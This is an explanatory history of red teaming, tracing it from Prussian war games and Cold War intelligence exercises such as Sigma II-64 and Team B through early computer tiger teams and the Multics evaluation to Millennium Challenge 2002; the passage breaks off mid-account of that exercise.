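# The origins of red teaming in war games, intelligence analysis and computer security

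## What is a red team, and how did it grow out of war games and intelligence work?

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, systems or beliefs. Its members may be employees or outsiders, and may serve for an afternoon or for years. The organisation invites the challenge, which distinguishes a red team from a hostile critic or a real enemy. The side being challenged is called the blue team.

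The term "red team" covers different kinds of work. Some red teams play the enemy in a military exercise or map game, making the decisions they think an adversary would make. Some attack a real system with its owner's permission, as the "tiger teams" that broke into military computers did in the 1970s. Others argue against a judgement by building a different reading of the evidence behind it, a practice that intelligence agencies call alternative analysis. Someone assigned to argue the opposite case, whatever he believes, is called a devil's advocate.

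Definitions of red teaming differ in how much of this they include. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, includes all of it and adds panels of senior people whom an executive consults for independent judgement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a much narrower definition, which the Washington news station WTOP repeats in *Red teaming* (2026). It covers only groups authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems.

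The distinction matters because these jobs yield different kinds of proof. A team that breaks into a building has shown that there is a way in. A team that wins a war game has shown something about real war only to the extent that the game's rules resemble one. An argument can persuade everyone in the room and still be wrong. A failed break-in is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it shows only that this team, with its skill and the time it had, found no way in.

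### The two-sided war game

Playing the enemy is the oldest of the three, and the Prussian army gave it its modern form. In 1812, Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented his Kriegsspiel ("war game"), played on modelled terrain, to King Frederick William III. His son, a lieutenant in the Guard Artillery, adapted it for play on a map in 1824.

Each side was a team of officers who wrote their orders in a separate room, as Schuurman explains in *Models of war 1770–1830* (2017). An umpire in a central room moved the pieces as ordered and decided what each side could see of the other. He was typically a senior officer, and he used his own judgement when the written rules didn't cover a situation. Schuurman regards this as the designers' best idea. The rule book could stay short because the umpire handled the complexity and could forbid a move that no real army would make.

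McHugh's *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (1966), a textbook for students at the US Naval War College, describes how the 1824 version worked. Lead pieces stood for the troops, red for one side and blue for the other. A director gave both teams a common account of the situation and each team a private one. Each move covered two minutes of fighting, and dice helped settle the clashes.

Modern war games keep most of this. The director and umpires are now called the white cell, or control. The *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), from CART, a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany, defines them as the people who coordinate or facilitate the activity. Control gives red and blue a scenario. Each team decides what to do without seeing the other's plans and submits its moves. Control then adjudicates, which means working out the combined result of both teams' moves, using fixed rules,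 dice, a computer or professional judgement. It tells each team what that side would plausibly know, advances the clock and asks for the next move. A critique follows the last round.

Adjudication gives those running the game a great deal of power. According to McHugh, a director may overrule the umpires, strengthen or weaken a side's forces during play, or stop the game once it has served its purpose. These interventions can be legitimate in a teaching exercise but can ruin a test. The Defense Science Board recounts that when the Japanese fleet rehearsed its Midway operation over four days in May 1942, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside rulings that went against the Japanese side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, as they did a month later. The answer was vague, and nobody prepared for that possibility.

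Players can spoil a game too. The younger Reisswitz expected officers to practice reading maps and choosing positions, and to learn from the discussion afterwards. He insisted that the point was not to win. But the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* reports that as Kriegsspiel grew more competitive, many players began to use and abuse the rules to win.

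In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, extended the method from battles to diplomacy. Its social scientists ran games in which specialists on a country played that country's government and referees judged whether their moves were plausible. The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency, created in 1961, ran larger games of this kind four or five times a year. Up to 45 staff might prepare a scenario for about 30 to 35 players, whom the agency recruited discreetly from the State Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the major military commands.

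### Sigma II-64

The agency staged its best-known game, Sigma II-64, in a secure room in the Pentagon between 8 and 17 September 1964, about a month after the Gulf of Tonkin incident had drawn the United States further into Vietnam. RAND designed and umpired it. The military wanted to know, among other things, whether bombing North Vietnam would weaken its support for the insurgency in the South.

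The blue team included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. On the red team, Ray Cline of the CIA was responsible for China's goals, and Harry Rowen, a Defense Department official, played Ho Chi Minh. Each side had a senior policy team and an action team, and a control group oversaw all four.

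Control opened with a scenario set seven months ahead, on 12 April 1965, in which the president had already ordered marines to Vietnam on 26 February. (Real marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March 1965.) Blue began by mobilising part of the US armed forces and sending troops to South Vietnam and Thailand. Red avoided fighting this force directly and instead worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government, courted Thailand away from the Americans and had the Viet Cong shell airfields that US forces were using.

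Blue answered with more divisions and more bombing. By the end of the first day, it had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list, and Red was publicising the horror of the raids. In the next round, Blue mined Haiphong harbour and bombed airfields, bridges and the North's only machine-tool plant, but fighters kept infiltrating the South unchecked. Red leaked to the world's press that Washington might use nuclear weapons, and its forces overran an American battalion in Laos. By the last day, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and striking targets in China.

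The game's organisers concluded that bombing could do little damage to North Vietnam's largely self-sufficient farming economy and would probably stiffen its will to fight. Blue's plan would also need more troops than the United States could raise without a national emergency. The results went against the assumption that gradually heavier bombing could bring victory, but in March 1965 the United States began such a campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder.

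Sigma II-64 was in part an accurate forecast that officials ignored. But the umpires decided what the bombs achieved, so the finding that bombing failed was partly their own expert opinion. On the first day, Control also ruled out Chinese troops fighting for Red and nuclear weapons for Blue, so players could learn little about either. The game's best evidence came from Red's play. A thinking opponent could counter each of Blue's moves with far fewer resources than Blue had used, and the people advising the president were there to see it. Even so, the result did not dictate a policy, because the failure of gradual bombing could be an argument against bombing at all or only against doing it gradually. LeMay, who had played on the side whose plan failed, recommended a sudden and overwhelming 16-day air campaign.

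### Where the name came from

The usual account is that American strategists of the early 1960s called the enemy side red because it stood for the Soviet Union. WTOP, citing the World Economic Forum, credits the Cold War US military with popularising the idea. The CyberWire's *red teaming (noun)*, an episode of a computer security podcast, traces the colours to the Prussians instead.

War games used red and blue before the Cold War. Prussian officers were moving red and blue pieces across a map in 1824, although McHugh's description does not identify red as the enemy; the colours simply distinguished the two sides. Between the world wars, American planners gave each country a colour. The United States was blue, Japan was orange and Britain was red. Blue therefore already meant the home side, but red meant the British navy rather than the Soviet one.

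By 1964 red stood for the enemy in general, at least in the Pentagon. In the war game Sigma II-64 it mainly represented Hanoi, the Viet Cong and Beijing. When players in the Sigma series needed a separate Soviet team, they coloured it green and put it inside the red one. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, also used the terms where no foreign enemy was involved. He assembled a red team and a blue team to examine which contractor should build an experimental aircraft.

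A 1963 article by Robert Davis on arms control simulation appears to contain one of the earliest printed uses of the phrase "red team". The phrase may be much older, since the Pentagon classified its games. Red was the colour of communism, which must have helped the name to stick, but it is uncertain who first used it and whether they had the Soviet Union in mind. The term "red teaming" seems to have come later. In 2003 the Defense Science Board still described it, in its current sense, as a relatively new term for things that armies had done for a long time.

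### Playing the Soviets, and looking past them

The Soviet Union was the most important opponent for American war gamers, and it was hard to play. In *Being “Red”*, the historian David Alan Rosenberg traces this problem at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, back to the games against Japan. Students played both sides, and the college had no dedicated Orange (Japanese) team because its staff assumed that any navy with similar ships would fight in a similar way. This was an example of mirror-imaging, or expecting an enemy to think as you do.

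Admiral Chester Nimitz later wrote that the games had been so thorough that nothing in the Pacific war was strange or unexpected. Rosenberg points out that Nimitz was talking about strategy and supply. The games had worked well in those areas, and had shown by the early 1930s that the United States might lose. But they did not prepare officers for Japanese tactics, which surprised the US Navy badly from Pearl Harbor to Guadalcanal.

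By the mid-1970s the Soviet navy had become a serious ocean-going force, and naval intelligence knew that it approached war differently. A player now had to know how Soviet commanders made decisions as well as what their ships could do. Rosenberg writes that visiting admirals and students had also long treated the games as a personal contest, and tried to beat their colleagues instead of playing red realistically.

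The Navy responded in April 1976 by taking the red side away from visiting players. Naval intelligence sent a detachment of a captain, a more junior line officer, a civilian analyst and a secretary to Newport to serve as a permanent opposition team. They would direct the Soviet side themselves or support whoever commanded it, and would research the Soviet navy between games. This dealt with the rivalry, but it could reduce mirror-imaging only as far as the intelligence was accurate, because a red team that plays from the best available estimate also repeats that estimate's mistakes.

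Another way around the problem is to stop imitating the enemy. The US Navy had been doing this since the early 1970s in its security programme for ballistic missile submarines, the part of the US nuclear force that depends on staying hidden to survive. The programme looked for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit to put the submarines at risk. According to the Defense Science Board, its analysts worked from physics and from what was operationally possible, and did not have to guess at Soviet culture or intentions. Any trace of a submarine that a sensor could in principle detect counted as a finding, whether or not the Soviets had thought of looking for it.

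The arrangement lasted, and the team had stable funding, access to the details of the submarines and freedom to criticise. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order corrections. Any way it discovered of finding American submarines might also help the Navy hunt Soviet ones. In the mid-1980s the emphasis shifted to assessing what intelligence agencies had found, and later work also covered terrorism and security in port.

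When a technical red team of this kind finds no weakness, it can make a strong case that none exists, stronger than a war game can, because the laws of physics are the same for both navies. That case still depends on the team having considered the right physics. If the team does find a feasible weakness, somebody has to judge whether an enemy is likely to pursue it before treating it as a threat.

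### Colby's devil's advocate

Intelligence analysts also make that kind of judgement, but they have no umpire and learn that they were wrong only from later events. On 4 October 1973, two days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the American agencies wrote in their joint watch report that a major Arab-Israeli war remained unlikely.

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for a month. He wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies had failed to give a clear warning, and he agreed with Kissinger that the problem was less a lack of facts than how they were interpreted. "Somehow", he wrote, the analytical process needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. By January 1974 his staff had tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who oversaw the effort, was asking how to make the role permanent.

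The resulting proposal, in November 1974, was based largely on interviews with current and former heads of the analytic offices. Most opposed the idea. They thought that analysts should argue things out among themselves while drafting, and that many papers had deadlines too short for a formal challenge. Some found the role artificial and thought an advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone, including him, knows he is acting. One senior official asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a dissent that the agencies saw no reason to believe. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of the major estimates, wrote in a reply headed "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

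Richard Shryock, whose division had produced the proposal, thought that his colleagues had misunderstood its purpose. In his view, the challenger was there to make the analysts rethink their conclusions, not to give customers a rival one. The challenger did not need to know more than the analysts, and was useful because he did not share their preconceptions or read all of the day's intelligence. This is a fair answer to the worry about confusing policymakers, but it does not address the charge of play-acting.

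The division observed that managers generally found the options least likely to have any real effect the most acceptable, which is true well beyond the CIA. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal to use an advocate only for particular papers, where the subject was unusually important, the judgement was controversial or an error would have serious consequences. No known record shows that he acted on it. Israel, which had come much closer to disaster, did set up a standing unit to argue against the prevailing assessment.

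### Team B and the Red Cell

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments, and opponents of détente repeated the accusation. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a competing assessment of Soviet strategic forces. Colby resisted the request, but George H. W. Bush, who succeeded him as CIA director, approved it in May 1976.

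The exercise matched the government's analysts, Team A, against outside experts, Team B, who saw the same highly classified data. The three contests covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic objectives. The first two were quiet and constructive, but the third made the name "Team B" notorious. The outside panel in that contest, chaired by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, concluded that the official estimates suffered from mirror-imaging, meaning that American analysts assumed the Soviets, like themselves, saw nuclear war as something to deter. The panel held that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win such a war, and that the official estimates understated both their intentions and their weapons. The findings leaked to the press soon after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election.

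Critics have disputed the facts in Team B's report. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the US arms control agency from 1977, reviewed the report's specific claims about weapons and judged them all wrong. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution found that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved mistaken, and that its corrections to the official figures always enlarged the threat. That pattern suggests the errors were not due to chance. Paul Warnke, another arms control official, blamed the choice of members, saying that everyone on the panel on objectives had made a career of viewing the Soviet Union with alarm.

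Pipes never accepted this. He said in 2003 that his team had addressed only whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from the American one, and that later evidence had fully proved that it did. Derek Leebaert, a Cold War historian, concedes that Team B made mistakes but argues that Russian sources support it on the key issues, and that the CIA gave way on Soviet war strategy when the two teams debated in 1976.

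The political scientist Richard Betts suggests how both camps could feel vindicated. Soviet doctrine for fighting a nuclear war, if one came, was plainly offensive, and hardly anyone disputed it. Whether Soviet leaders wanted such a war, or would seriously risk one, was a separate question, and the evidence pointed to a strong wish to avoid it. Team B inferred the leaders' aims from evidence about the doctrine. On this reading, Pipes was right about the doctrine, but the critics have the stronger case on both the bomber forecast and the broader account of Soviet aims.

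Colby's planners had taken for granted that a red team would argue a case assigned to it, as a devil's advocate does. Pipes and his colleagues on Team B argued a position they already held, in an ongoing political dispute, and directed much of their criticism at the analysts' methods and competence. The next official estimate nonetheless moved toward their position, though this doesn't show that they were right. Bush himself concluded that the approach lent itself to manipulation for purposes other than accuracy. A presidential commission on intelligence failures over Iraq revisited the case in 2005 and wanted contrarian groups that would do more than take a harder line.

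The CIA gained a standing unit only after another surprise attack. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director, George Tenet, ordered a "red cell" to think unconventionally about the whole range of the agency's subjects, and it was set up within days. The Red Cell was small and sat outside the main analytic offices, much as some of the planners of 1974 had imagined. It wrote short memoranda that were meant to provoke thought and were not presented as authoritative. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, it was exploring what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. Nobody could mistake a Red Cell paper for the agency's own view, which met the old objection about confusing policymakers. But the unit's record was hard to score, because a memorandum about a possibility is not wrong when the possibility fails to occur. Congress nevertheless wanted more of this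 work, and in 2004 it gave the new Director of National Intelligence responsibility for alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'" in the words of the statute.

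## How did breaking into computers become a way to test them?

Until the early 1960s most computers ran one user's program at a time. People handed in punched cards or tape at a computer centre and came back hours later for the output. An organisation could protect secrets in such a machine with guards and locks, much as it protected a filing cabinet.

A time-sharing computer switches so quickly between users at separate terminals that each seems to have it to himself. By 1963 one such system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 people at once. Time-sharing saved users a great deal of waiting, but it also put their programs and data in the same memory at the same time. Universities mainly worried that one program might accidentally overwrite another. The armed forces had a harder problem, because they wanted people with different security clearances to share a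 machine. Software alone would then have to keep a user cleared only for Secret material from reading Top Secret files.

MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the first clear public statement of the computer security problem to the Spring Joint Computer Conference of 1967. Willis Ware of RAND opened the session. RAND, better known to the Pentagon for its war games, had by then also run penetration studies for the government, which tried to get round the security controls of early time-sharing systems. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told the conference that a secure system had to treat its users' programs as hostile. Some products on the market could stop one program from writing to another's memory but not from reading it, so they did not protect against spying.

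The same year, a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense realised that it had no policy on this. Ware led a task force to write one. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report, concluded that existing technology could secure a closed system, in which every user had a clearance and guards protected every terminal and line, but not an open one with uncleared users at unprotected terminals.

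Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought Ware's group had described the problem but offered almost no solutions, so in 1972 he commissioned a second study. The resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concentrated on the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system, the software that runs the machine and controls who may see what. Manufacturers had designed their controls to contain accidents and dismissed the idea that a customer would attack on purpose.

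Part of the evidence came from tiger teams. No known team had failed to break in. Anderson and his panel still doubted that such teams were a good test, because the result depended so heavily on who was in them. If a team failed, the panel wrote, one could say only that the system's security was unknown.

The panel estimated that someone familiar with an ordinary system could break into it for less than $3,000, and that repairing every known flaw would raise the cost to about $8,000, including up to three months spent looking for a new flaw. Even the higher figure may have been an overestimate. Repairing one large system after a successful break-in took more than 250 changes and, with testing, 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than a week's work.

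### The Multics evaluation

Multics, a time-sharing system conceived in 1965 and developed at MIT, was much harder to break into than most systems because its designers had made security a goal from the start. The Air Force wanted to use it in the Pentagon for people with different security clearances. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes an attempt to break its security between March 1972 and June 1973.

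The attackers were not neutral. Honeywell, the manufacturer, had turned down an Air Force proposal to improve the system's security, saying it was already good enough. Karger and Schell explain in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that the evaluation was meant to supply evidence that it was not. Their motives matter less here than they would in an argument about Soviet intentions, because a break-in either works or doesn't.

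Both men had worked on Multics at MIT, though they had left months before anyone proposed the evaluation. They bought computer time at MIT like other customers and used no privileged accounts on the systems they attacked. They could read the system's source code, as any MIT user could. They also had a second Multics machine, at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, where they could practise an attack before trying it at MIT. Their rules were to behave as a real agent would, taking or altering sensitive data without the administrators noticing, but to do no real harm.

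They set out to find one weakness each in the hardware, software and operating procedures. For the hardware, they wrote a program that tested the machine's protective circuits about once a minute, for 1,100 hours over a year. No component failed, but the program exposed a design error. A certain arrangement of instructions made the processor skip its check on whether a user was allowed to see a piece of data. Honeywell's engineers had introduced the error while modifying the MIT machine and then copied it to every other site.

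The software had three exploitable flaws that let the team write to a protected part of memory. Multics kept each user's identity there and compared it with a list of who could open each file. By changing the identity, the team could pass for anyone, including the system administrator. It could then copy the password file and reset the dates that would have shown that someone had tampered with a file. Karger and Schell estimated that the main attacks took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time.

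The team also planted trap doors, hidden instructions that let an intruder back in after the original flaw is gone. In the well-known version of this story, Schell (1979) wrote in *Computer Security* that a trap door took up fewer than 10 of 100,000 instructions, that Honeywell could not find it even when told that it existed and how it worked, and that the company then shipped it to every Multics customer.

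The 2002 account is more complicated. It describes one working trap door that never reached other customers and a second that did. The team confirmed that the second had reached the Pentagon, but they had disarmed it, so someone would have had to change one instruction to make it dangerous. The 1974 report hinted at this trap door, but nobody found it from the hint. It was discovered about a year later, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. This version is less dramatic, but it still shows that a harmful trap door could have reached customers by the same route.

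Honeywell then brought out a new Multics computer that corrected all the flaws the team had reported. The team broke into that one too, at Honeywell's own plant in Phoenix, through a flaw that Schell traced to the corrections. They found and exploited it in less than five hours. In September 1973 the team announced its success by printing an unauthorised message on the operator's console. The message quoted a Honeywell press release that had falsely claimed that all the problems were fixed and that the Air Force now certified the system. Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March.

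The evaluation led Honeywell to build the security improvements it had at first refused and include them in the standard product. Karger and Schell had judged Multics significantly better than its rivals, and good enough for a setting in which every user held at least a Secret clearance. They ruled it out for open use unless someone rebuilt its core.

### The flaw hypothesis method

The early tiger teams relied heavily on talent. The System Development Corporation, a company that had split off from RAND, turned their work into a procedure called the flaw hypothesis method. A few years after the Multics evaluation, twelve students in a graduate class at the University of Michigan spent a semester using it on the Michigan Terminal System, which served about 25,000 accounts. Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues describe the students' work in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*.

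The university's computing centre had invited the attack, and it gave the students full documentation, the program listings and lectures by its staff. After several weeks of study, they worked through a repeating cycle of three stages:

1. They guessed where flaws might lie, from the history of other systems, from odd or forbidden commands and from their own experience as users.
2. They checked each guess, first by thinking it through, then against the listings and, if it survived, with a live test.
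3. They asked whether a confirmed flaw was one case of a wider mistake, which would suggest new guesses.

One of their discoveries shows why the third stage is useful. When a user's program made a request to the system, it supplied a list of memory addresses where the answers should go. The system checked that all these addresses belonged to the user and then began work. But the list was in the user's memory, so the first answer could overwrite an address further down the list after the check. The next answer would then be written to a protected area. The students found the same mistake in several routines, so repairing one would have achieved little. Schell's team had found a similar flaw in Multics, where a user could change a request after the system had approved it but before the system acted on it.

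The students achieved several total penetrations, in which they could have taken control of the whole machine. They also found ways to get free computer time and a rare sequence of instructions that made the system hang. The file system withstood every direct attack. Hebbard and colleagues judged that the system gave its users excellent security, partly because such an intensive effort had found only a few critical flaws. But they also reported that they were finding flaws at an increasing rate when the semester ended, so the number they found gives little indication of how many remained.

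Universities still teach the method. According to course slides from UC Davis (2025), a penetration study is useful for its documentation and conclusions, not for whether the break-in succeeded. This is sensible, since a failed attempt means little without a written record of what the team tried.

### The case against penetrate and patch

By 1979 Schell had seen tiger teams succeed repeatedly, but he wrote that the greater danger would come when people found it plausible that a computer was secure because a team had failed to break into it. Testing every possible program would take longer than the sun would last, so any real test could cover only a small sample. He gave several reasons to expect that repairing the flaws it found would not be enough.

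New people tended to find new holes, even after earlier teams had found all they could, and a real attacker would probably bring new people. The holes usually came from oversights in a difficult design rather than from stupidity, so the repairs were likely to contain oversights too. An attacker could perfect his method on a similar machine elsewhere, as the Multics team had done. He could also plant a trap door that lay dormant until he used it, but most tiger teams looked for accidental flaws. The designer had to find every hole because an attacker needed only one.

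Schell took his examples only from evaluations he took part in, and he warned against using them to judge which flaws or manufacturers were worst. But his point about failed attacks does not depend on the examples.

His alternative was the security kernel, a small piece of software, with its supporting hardware, that controls all access to information. No other program can alter it, and it is simple enough to verify completely. The rest of the operating system can then contain mistakes, or even trap doors, without exposing secrets.

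Proving a kernel correct requires an exact definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, developed the best-known definition in the 1970s. Its first rule, "no read up", bars a user or program from reading anything above its clearance. Its second, "no write down", bars a program that is reading information at one level from writing to a lower one. The second rule guards against Trojan horses, programs that do a useful job while secretly copying classified data to where an uncleared user can find it.

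The proof works by induction. If the computer starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every operation the kernel permits leads from one such state to another, then the computer can never reach a state that breaks the rules, however many operations it performs and whoever wrote the programs. An evaluator therefore has to check only a short list of operations and doesn't need to anticipate every possible attack.

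A prototype of about 1,000 instructions was running by 1974. A tiger team attacked it and failed, but Schell mentioned this only in passing, and by his own argument the failed attack proved very little.

Full-scale systems were much harder to verify. As MacKenzie and Pottinger recount, even a program that manages a printer has to break the "no write down" rule if it handles documents at several security levels, so someone must prove separately that it can be trusted. Programs can also signal to each other in ways the model leaves out, for instance by locking and unlocking a shared file. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles verified 35 to 40 per cent of one kernel and never finished. A group at SRI International spent seven years on a "Provably Secure Operating System" and ended by suggesting that the P might stand for "potentially". A proof about a design also does not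 cover mistakes made in building it, and Schell admitted that the prototype's implementation had relied more on careful engineering and testing than on mathematics.

The Air Force ordered an end to its computer security programme in August 1976, with $8 million of work complete and about $10 million still to spend. Schell, who had managed the programme, complained that sceptics wanted to see enemy agents caught in the act. Others later built kernels that met the highest government standard, but the major manufacturers largely ignored them. Karger and Schell report that vendors blamed customers for not wanting to pay for high security, while customers said nobody had offered it.

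Penetration testing faced no such obstacles. It worked on the systems people already owned, cost little, and produced a list of things to fix. Official rules also helped to establish it. The Pentagon's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, took shape in the early 1980s and drew heavily on the kernel idea. But according to Weissman's *Security Penetration Testing Guideline*, a product also had to undergo penetration testing to earn any of the three highest ratings, B2, B3 and A1. An attack on the finished product might catch mistakes that a proof about its design had missed. Most buyers, however, got the testing without the proof. Even Karger later worked in an IBM laboratory that broke into systems with their owners' permission.

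### Eligible Receiver 97

These tests were all aimed at machines, but in June 1997 the Pentagon's Eligible Receiver 97 exercise also tested the people defending them. It combined a war game with a real break-in. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies towards their countries. An inter-agency blue team had to recommend how to respond.

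*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise's design from declassified documents and an earlier history by the journalist Fred Kaplan. In the first phase, the attackers targeted the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities. In the second, they attacked the military's telephone, fax and computer networks, starting with Pacific Command, to stop commanders from seeing what was happening. A third part, unknown to the public until 2018, added physical attacks to the scenario, including taking hostages at satellite tracking stations and hijacking a ship.

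The red team used ordinary equipment and tools freely available on the internet to get into Defense Department networks, and it seriously degraded the military's ability to command its forces. Its chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, later said that the blue team was on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30 per cent of what it had. The defenders' difficulties were partly organisational. A Marine general who was observing noted that it was hard to tell a crime from an attack by a foreign state, and therefore hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond.

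The break-ins are stronger evidence than the results of a game like Sigma II-64, because the red team actually entered the Pentagon's networks, while the game's umpires had to decide what the bombs had destroyed. People still had to judge what a hostile state would have gained by breaking in, as they would in any war game. Much of the record remains secret, and some of the most vivid testimony comes from the red team's own leaders, who have campaigned for the record's release.

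In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command. Martelle credits the Eligible Receiver exercise with leading directly to it, but a real emergency also contributed. A few months after the exercise, intruders broke into military computers in an incident called Solar Sunrise, which exposed the same weakness in the chain of responsibility. Eligible Receiver also sped up an existing plan for computer network alert levels, so some officials had evidently seen the need beforehand.

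### Penetration tests and red team exercises

The Michigan study and Eligible Receiver illustrate two practices that people often confuse. The Michigan students were doing a penetration test. They had an agreed target, and the staff knew about the attack and helped with it. The aim was to find as many flaws as possible so that the computing centre could repair them, not to test whether the staff would notice an intruder.

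A red team exercise starts from an adversary's goal, such as disrupting military command, and the attackers may use any permitted route to it. They usually keep their plans from most of the defenders, because the exercise also tests whether the defenders detect the attack and respond well. The exercise is a poor way to list flaws, since a team that has found one way in has little reason to look for others. A failed attack is also harder to interpret, because the system may have been strong, the defenders alert or the red team weak. The boundary between red teaming and searching for flaws is not sharp, however. The Multics team was looking for flaws in a product, but it tried to avoid detection as a spy would.

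The European Union has made the second practice compulsory for part of its financial sector, under the name "threat-led penetration testing". The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo such a test at least every three years, unless a regulator changes the interval. The testers use intelligence about who might attack the firm, and how, to imitate those attackers against its live systems.

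Detailed rules have been in force since July 2025. They require at least twelve weeks of active attack, which only a small control team inside the firm knows about. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the events together. Because the tests are three years apart, 2026 falls within the first cycle, and a firm that regulators have selected may not have completed a test yet. When it does, it receives an attestation that it carried out the test as the rules require, but this does not certify that the firm is secure.

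## When does a red team change what an organisation does? Micah Zenko's answer and the evidence

Only some red teams change what their sponsors do. After the Air Force broke into Multics, Honeywell built security features it had once refused to build. But the United States began bombing North Vietnam six months after the players of Sigma II-64 had watched a bombing campaign fail in the game. Micah Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tried to explain the difference in his book *Red Team* (2015).

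Its central claim is that "you cannot grade your own homework". An excerpt published with the WBUR radio interview *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015) gives two reasons. People judge their own work badly, partly because they look for evidence that they are right. Employees also come to share the outlook of their workplace and the preferences of their bosses. Zenko's example is the CIA's detention and interrogation programme after the September 11 attacks, which included torture. The staff who ran it and contractors who earned money from it judged it effective. The agency later acknowledged that the only outside analysis had relied on two reviewers, one of whom lacked the expertise to do the job and the other the necessary information.

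Zenko thinks an informed red team would have given a more realistic verdict, which is plausible. But senior CIA officials had already declined to order one, despite requests from the national security adviser and the Senate's intelligence committee, and they might have ignored its findings too.

Zenko's *Red Team* sorts red teaming into three types: simulations such as war games, vulnerability probes such as penetration tests, and alternative analyses like those of the CIA's Red Cell. Zenko interviewed more than 200 people. The book has seventeen case studies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes. The cases range from hackers who showed how to steal phone data through a small Verizon signal booster to companies that rehearse their competitors' moves before a big decision.

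### The six practices

Zenko draws six practices from this material. Matthew Cancian (2017), reviewing *Red Team* in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, gives their wording.

Zenko puts "The Boss Must Buy In" first. A red team is useless if a leader wants cover for a decision already made, or if someone else has forced the team on him. At the book's launch, hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko said that without the boss's support a team gets no resources or access, and nobody listens to what it produces. He later wrote for the Council that nearly all leaders claim to value dissent but few encourage it, partly because they assume somebody will warn them of any serious problem in time.

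The second practice, "Outside and Objective, While Inside and Aware", is about the team's position. One Marine told Zenko that his red team had been like children at the kids' table, working in a separate building where nobody paid attention to them. But a team too close to the organisation starts to think like everyone else there. The members should be "Fearless Skeptics with Finesse", independent enough to object but tactful enough that people listen.

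"Have a Big Bag of Tricks" means fitting the method to the problem. The tricks need not be sophisticated. Cancian notes that the best computer red teams use only simple techniques that a real attacker might try.

"Be Willing to Hear Bad News and Act on It" is also advice against commissioning a red team whose findings will be ignored, because staff who see its report filed away learn that dissent is pointless. The reason for "Red Team Just Enough, But No More" is that constant challenge can stop an organisation getting anything done. Zenko says it can also strain a military staff whose members work side by side for up to 20 hours a day.

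Zenko is wary of treating these as a recipe. James King, reviewing the book for the Small Wars Journal, notes that the chapter on best practices opens with a quotation telling readers to run away from the term. The first and fifth practices are also weak as explanations, because an organisation that acted on a red team's findings was obviously willing to act on them. The advice is useful only if it helps someone recognise real support beforehand, and the best-known case in the book shows how hard that can be.

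### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress had ordered the exercise, and the Pentagon spent two years and $250 million on it. More than 13,500 personnel took part over three weeks in July and August 2002, some in computer simulations and others in live manoeuvres. US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior information and technology would let American forces defeat an enemy quickly.

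In *Millennium Challenge* (2015), an article adapted from his book, Zenko describes a blue team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and a red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. Van Riper played a commander in a Gulf state resembling Iraq or Iran in 2007. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had chosen him for his deviousness and announced that the red side could win.

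Van Riper already had reason to doubt this. In an exercise the year before, the white cell had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise supported its ideas. When Van Riper complained, he was promised that the next one would be honest.

Early in the new exercise, Blue issued an ultimatum that ended by demanding surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. His side fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the American fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's missile defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

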